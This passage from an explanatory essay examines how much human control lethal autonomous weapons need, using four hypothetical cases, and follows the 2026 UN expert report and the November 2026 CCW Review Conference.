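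Automatic fire can endanger nearby ships. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, strips of material that reflect radar, to decoy an Iraqi missile. The Phalanx gun on USS Jarrett was in an automatic mode and fired at the chaff, and several rounds hit the Missouri. The crews had no more time to respond to the missile than a ship alone would have had, so slower approval wouldn't have been a good remedy. Ships that sail close together can instead agree on sectors where each gun may not fire, and warn each other before releasing chaff.

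The radar-seeking weapon is harder to justify because nobody can recall it, but the desert setting removes much of that difficulty. Staff can make most of the necessary judgement before launch if the timer is short and they have good reason to think that the only matching signals in the area come from the enemy's air-defence radars.

Suppose the commander then adds another radar to the target list, this one at a civilian airport, which the enemy air force has been using to direct fighters. That use can make the radar a lawful target for a time, although an attacker would still have to consider the danger to airliners. If the fighters leave an hour after the weapon's launch, the radar becomes a civilian object again, but its signal stays the same, so the weapon cannot detect the change. The commander should therefore use a weapon that someone can recall, or take the radar off the list.

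The ICRC's proposal to limit targets to objects that are military by nature would prevent this mistake. Its example of an object whose status changes is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers. A tank's status can't change in that way, though its crew can still surrender.

Military necessity is most plausible for the drone hunting tanks, because the enemy is preventing supervision, but the claim still needs checking. If the road is within 10 to 20 kilometres, the army may be able to use a fibre-optic drone and keep a pilot in control throughout. If it is further away, a commander might justify a short search of a road that civilians have left, with few permitted attacks and a target list limited to tanks. Recent photographs of the enemy's vehicles would help the staff judge whether the old test results still apply.

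Jamming justifies doing without a supervisor only while it lasts. A restored link makes it feasible to check targets and call off attacks, so the army should use it unless it is so easy to take over that using it would do more harm than good. Designers should make the drone request approval whenever it regains contact. Otherwise, a few minutes of interference at take-off could leave it unsupervised for the rest of the mission.

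**A weapon that attacks people in a city** fails on nearly every question. What looks like a rifle may be a tripod, and a running man may be fighting, fleeing or carrying a child to safety. A human has to judge each person, and an operator who just watches the weapon make that judgment will often notice a mistake only after it fires.

Suppose the army warns everyone to leave, and 95% of the city's 400,000 residents go, but 2,000 fighters remain. Suppose also that the software recognises 80% of fighters but mistakes 2% of civilians for fighters. If it examined everyone in the city before the evacuation, it would attack about 8,000 civilians and 1,600 fighters. Afterwards, it would attack about 400 civilians and the same 1,600 fighters. The evacuation greatly reduces the civilian share of those attacked, from 83% to 20%, but the result is still terrible. Civilians who stay keep their legal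 protection, whether they were too ill to travel or refused to go. The software would also have to recognise fighters who were wounded or surrendering.

Changing the target would help more than clearing people from the streets. If the same weapon attacked only uncrewed ground vehicles, supervision would be much easier because nobody would need to judge whether a person was a fighter. A city would still be a difficult place to use the weapon, since people near the vehicles could be killed.

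In each of these cases the weapon's software stays the same while the surroundings or the orders change. A commander who accepts reduced supervision should therefore write down the facts that make it acceptable and assign someone to watch for changes. This might be the officer tracking friendly vessels in the ship's case, or the crew of a reconnaissance aircraft who can see traffic returning to the road in the drone's. If nobody can watch, permission for reduced supervision should last only as long as those facts are likely to hold.

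### The control measures in the 2026 UN report

The experts' report of September 2026 includes several of the same measures. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarised the adopted version for the preparatory meeting that followed, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript. He said the report requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict, and specifies how people exercise them. It also contains measures on responsibility, accountability and reducing risk at various stages of a weapon's life cycle. People must be able to understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances.

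The more detailed draft of December 2025 shows what the negotiators were working from. Under that text, which the GGE on LAWS had accepted only provisionally, states should:

- keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal obligations;
- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements;
- ensure that the system can't significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning in real time;
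- ensure that people can deactivate it in time "and/or" give it a mechanism that destroys, deactivates or neutralises it;
- confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

The draft also called for realistic testing, understandable displays, training, and steps against biased data and automation bias.

States then revised the text. UNODA lists another version of the rolling text from June 2026, a draft report from July and a revised draft from 3 September, before the final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The limit to military objects was gone by the summer, when the ICRC asked for a stricter version of it. On 3 September the chair said he had also deleted a paragraph on manufacturing, acquiring and transferring unlawful weapons. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), some governments rejected the word "shall" because it sounded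 like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened existing duties. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Armenia wanted the text to address the transfer and diversion of such weapons.

More changes followed in the last two days. Human Rights Watch reported that the adopted text no longer mentioned predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability or ethical considerations. The ICRC had called the provisions on predictability and reliability essential to meaningful control. Requiring that people can understand a weapon's effects does not replace those provisions. A person can understand how a die works without being able to predict the next throw, and a commander deciding whether to launch needs something closer to a prediction.

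#### Can a timer replace a person?

Under the December draft, whether people must be able to stop a weapon depends on how "and/or" is read. If it means "and", a radar-seeking weapon must have both a receiver for a stop order and a way to deactivate itself, but if "or" is enough, it can have a timer and no receiver. A weapon with 90 minutes left on its timer would then comply even if people at headquarters could see a hospital convoy approaching its target and had no way to stop the weapon.

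One reason to allow the choice is that a receiver can give hackers a way in. Another is that a stop order would rarely arrive in time for a weapon that flies for only four minutes. But the December wording doesn't limit the choice to such cases. A better wording would have required a working stop order unless the weapon's flight is very short or the link adds more danger than it removes.

It is unclear whether the adopted report kept the "and/or". Commenting on a draft from the final week, Human Rights Watch (2026) listed "the ability to deactivate or neutralize" the weapon among the measures that states should keep, but that phrase doesn't specify whether a person must have this ability. Deactivation appears in neither the chair's summary of the adopted report nor Human Rights Watch's assessment of it. These sources therefore don't establish that the December wording is the agreed rule,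 or that states agreed to require a human stop order.

#### Türkiye's reading

Just before the adoption, Türkiye stated for the record how it understood the text, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript. It said that the references to control and human judgement should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use, and that they set no legal standard beyond existing IHL.

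Requiring constant human control would prohibit every weapon the report covers, because they can all attack without a person's intervention. But control can be demanding without being constant. A commander might have to set a narrow area, arrange for someone to watch the traffic, and be able to order a stop.

Türkiye also said that paragraph 36(d) permits autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within mission parameters that a person has authorised. Navigation is easy to accept if it means that a drone may fly round a storm without leaving its search area. Self-protection is a broader term that could include jamming a radar that is tracking the drone or firing at the soldiers operating the radar. The person who authorises the mission should have to specify which of these the drone may do.

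Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new obligations. It also said that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. Other governments don't have to share that reading of the text, but it shows how little the consensus may have settled.

### What governments and the ICRC want

The ICRC wants a treaty that goes beyond existing law. It would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and restrict the rest by type of target, area, duration, situation and scale of use. In the four cases above, the treaty would ban outright the weapon that attacks people in the city. The ship's gun and the tank-hunting drone could remain lawful within limits. The radar-seeking weapon could attack military radars but not the airport's radar.

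The main argument against a ban on using autonomous weapons to target people is that it might prohibit a weapon that makes fewer mistakes than soldiers. The ICRC replied in its August paper that it had difficulty imagining realistic combat in which such a weapon would not create a significant risk of violations. A few unusual cases might exist, such as an underwater tunnel that only enemy divers use, but an exception for such cases would be difficult to police because an army could use the same weapon in a street. The ban seems justified on present evidence, and states could reconsider it if anyone showed that a weapon could reliably recognise surrender.

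The United States and Russia oppose new binding rules and say existing law is enough, according to *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. In September, Russia added that it saw no convincing argument for preventive restrictions and that these weapons had great advantages that could reduce harm under IHL. It also wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion.

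Existing law already forbids the worst uses in all four cases, but it doesn't specify how long a weapon may search, how many attacks it may make or whether anyone must be able to stop it. Governments that want discretion see this as an advantage, because diplomats can't set the right time limit for every weapon. The drawback is that two armies can obey the same principles on paper while one requires approval for each strike and the other lets a drone search for hours.

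The states seeking a treaty want to narrow that discretion. In March, several pressed for binding language that would require human judgement and control throughout a weapon's life, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). One delegation at the United Nations talks also argued for keeping human control in the text because, without it, investigators might be unable to establish who was legally responsible for a violation.

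In August, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, including 66 parties to the CCW. By September the total had reached 76, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties (about 55%). But the CCW decides by consensus, so a single party can block a proposal that all the others support.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

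The CCW's parties held their five-yearly review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. Campaigners wanted them to spend one year negotiating a new protocol, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiating a binding instrument. Khaama Press reported in *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* that around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach.

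Early on 21 November, the parties agreed on a two-year process instead. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the expert group may develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should be a binding protocol. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses a weaker verb, reported as "develop" in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The conference's president said the work would clarify which weapons states can prohibit under IHL and which they can only regulate.

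Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to start negotiating one immediately. It pointed out that the month before, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a call to negotiate an instrument. Both assessments are fair, because the parties have agreed for the first time to produce an instrument, but a non-binding declaration would also fulfil the mandate.

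The mandate also leaves the amount of control undecided. The experts still have to settle whether to ban weapons that target people, whether a timer can replace a stop order, and whether each government may judge for itself what control is appropriate. Until they do, an army planning any of the four missions above will follow its own standard.

In den Bosch warned in March that if the CCW failed to agree, some countries might make a treaty outside it, as governments did for anti-personnel mines in the 1990s and cluster munitions in 2008. Such a treaty could contain strict rules because its opponents would have no veto, but it would bind only the states that joined, and the United States and Russia have joined neither of the earlier two. Members may also leave when they feel threatened. Several European states have recently withdrawn from the mine treaty because they concluded that they might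 need mines to defend themselves against Russia.
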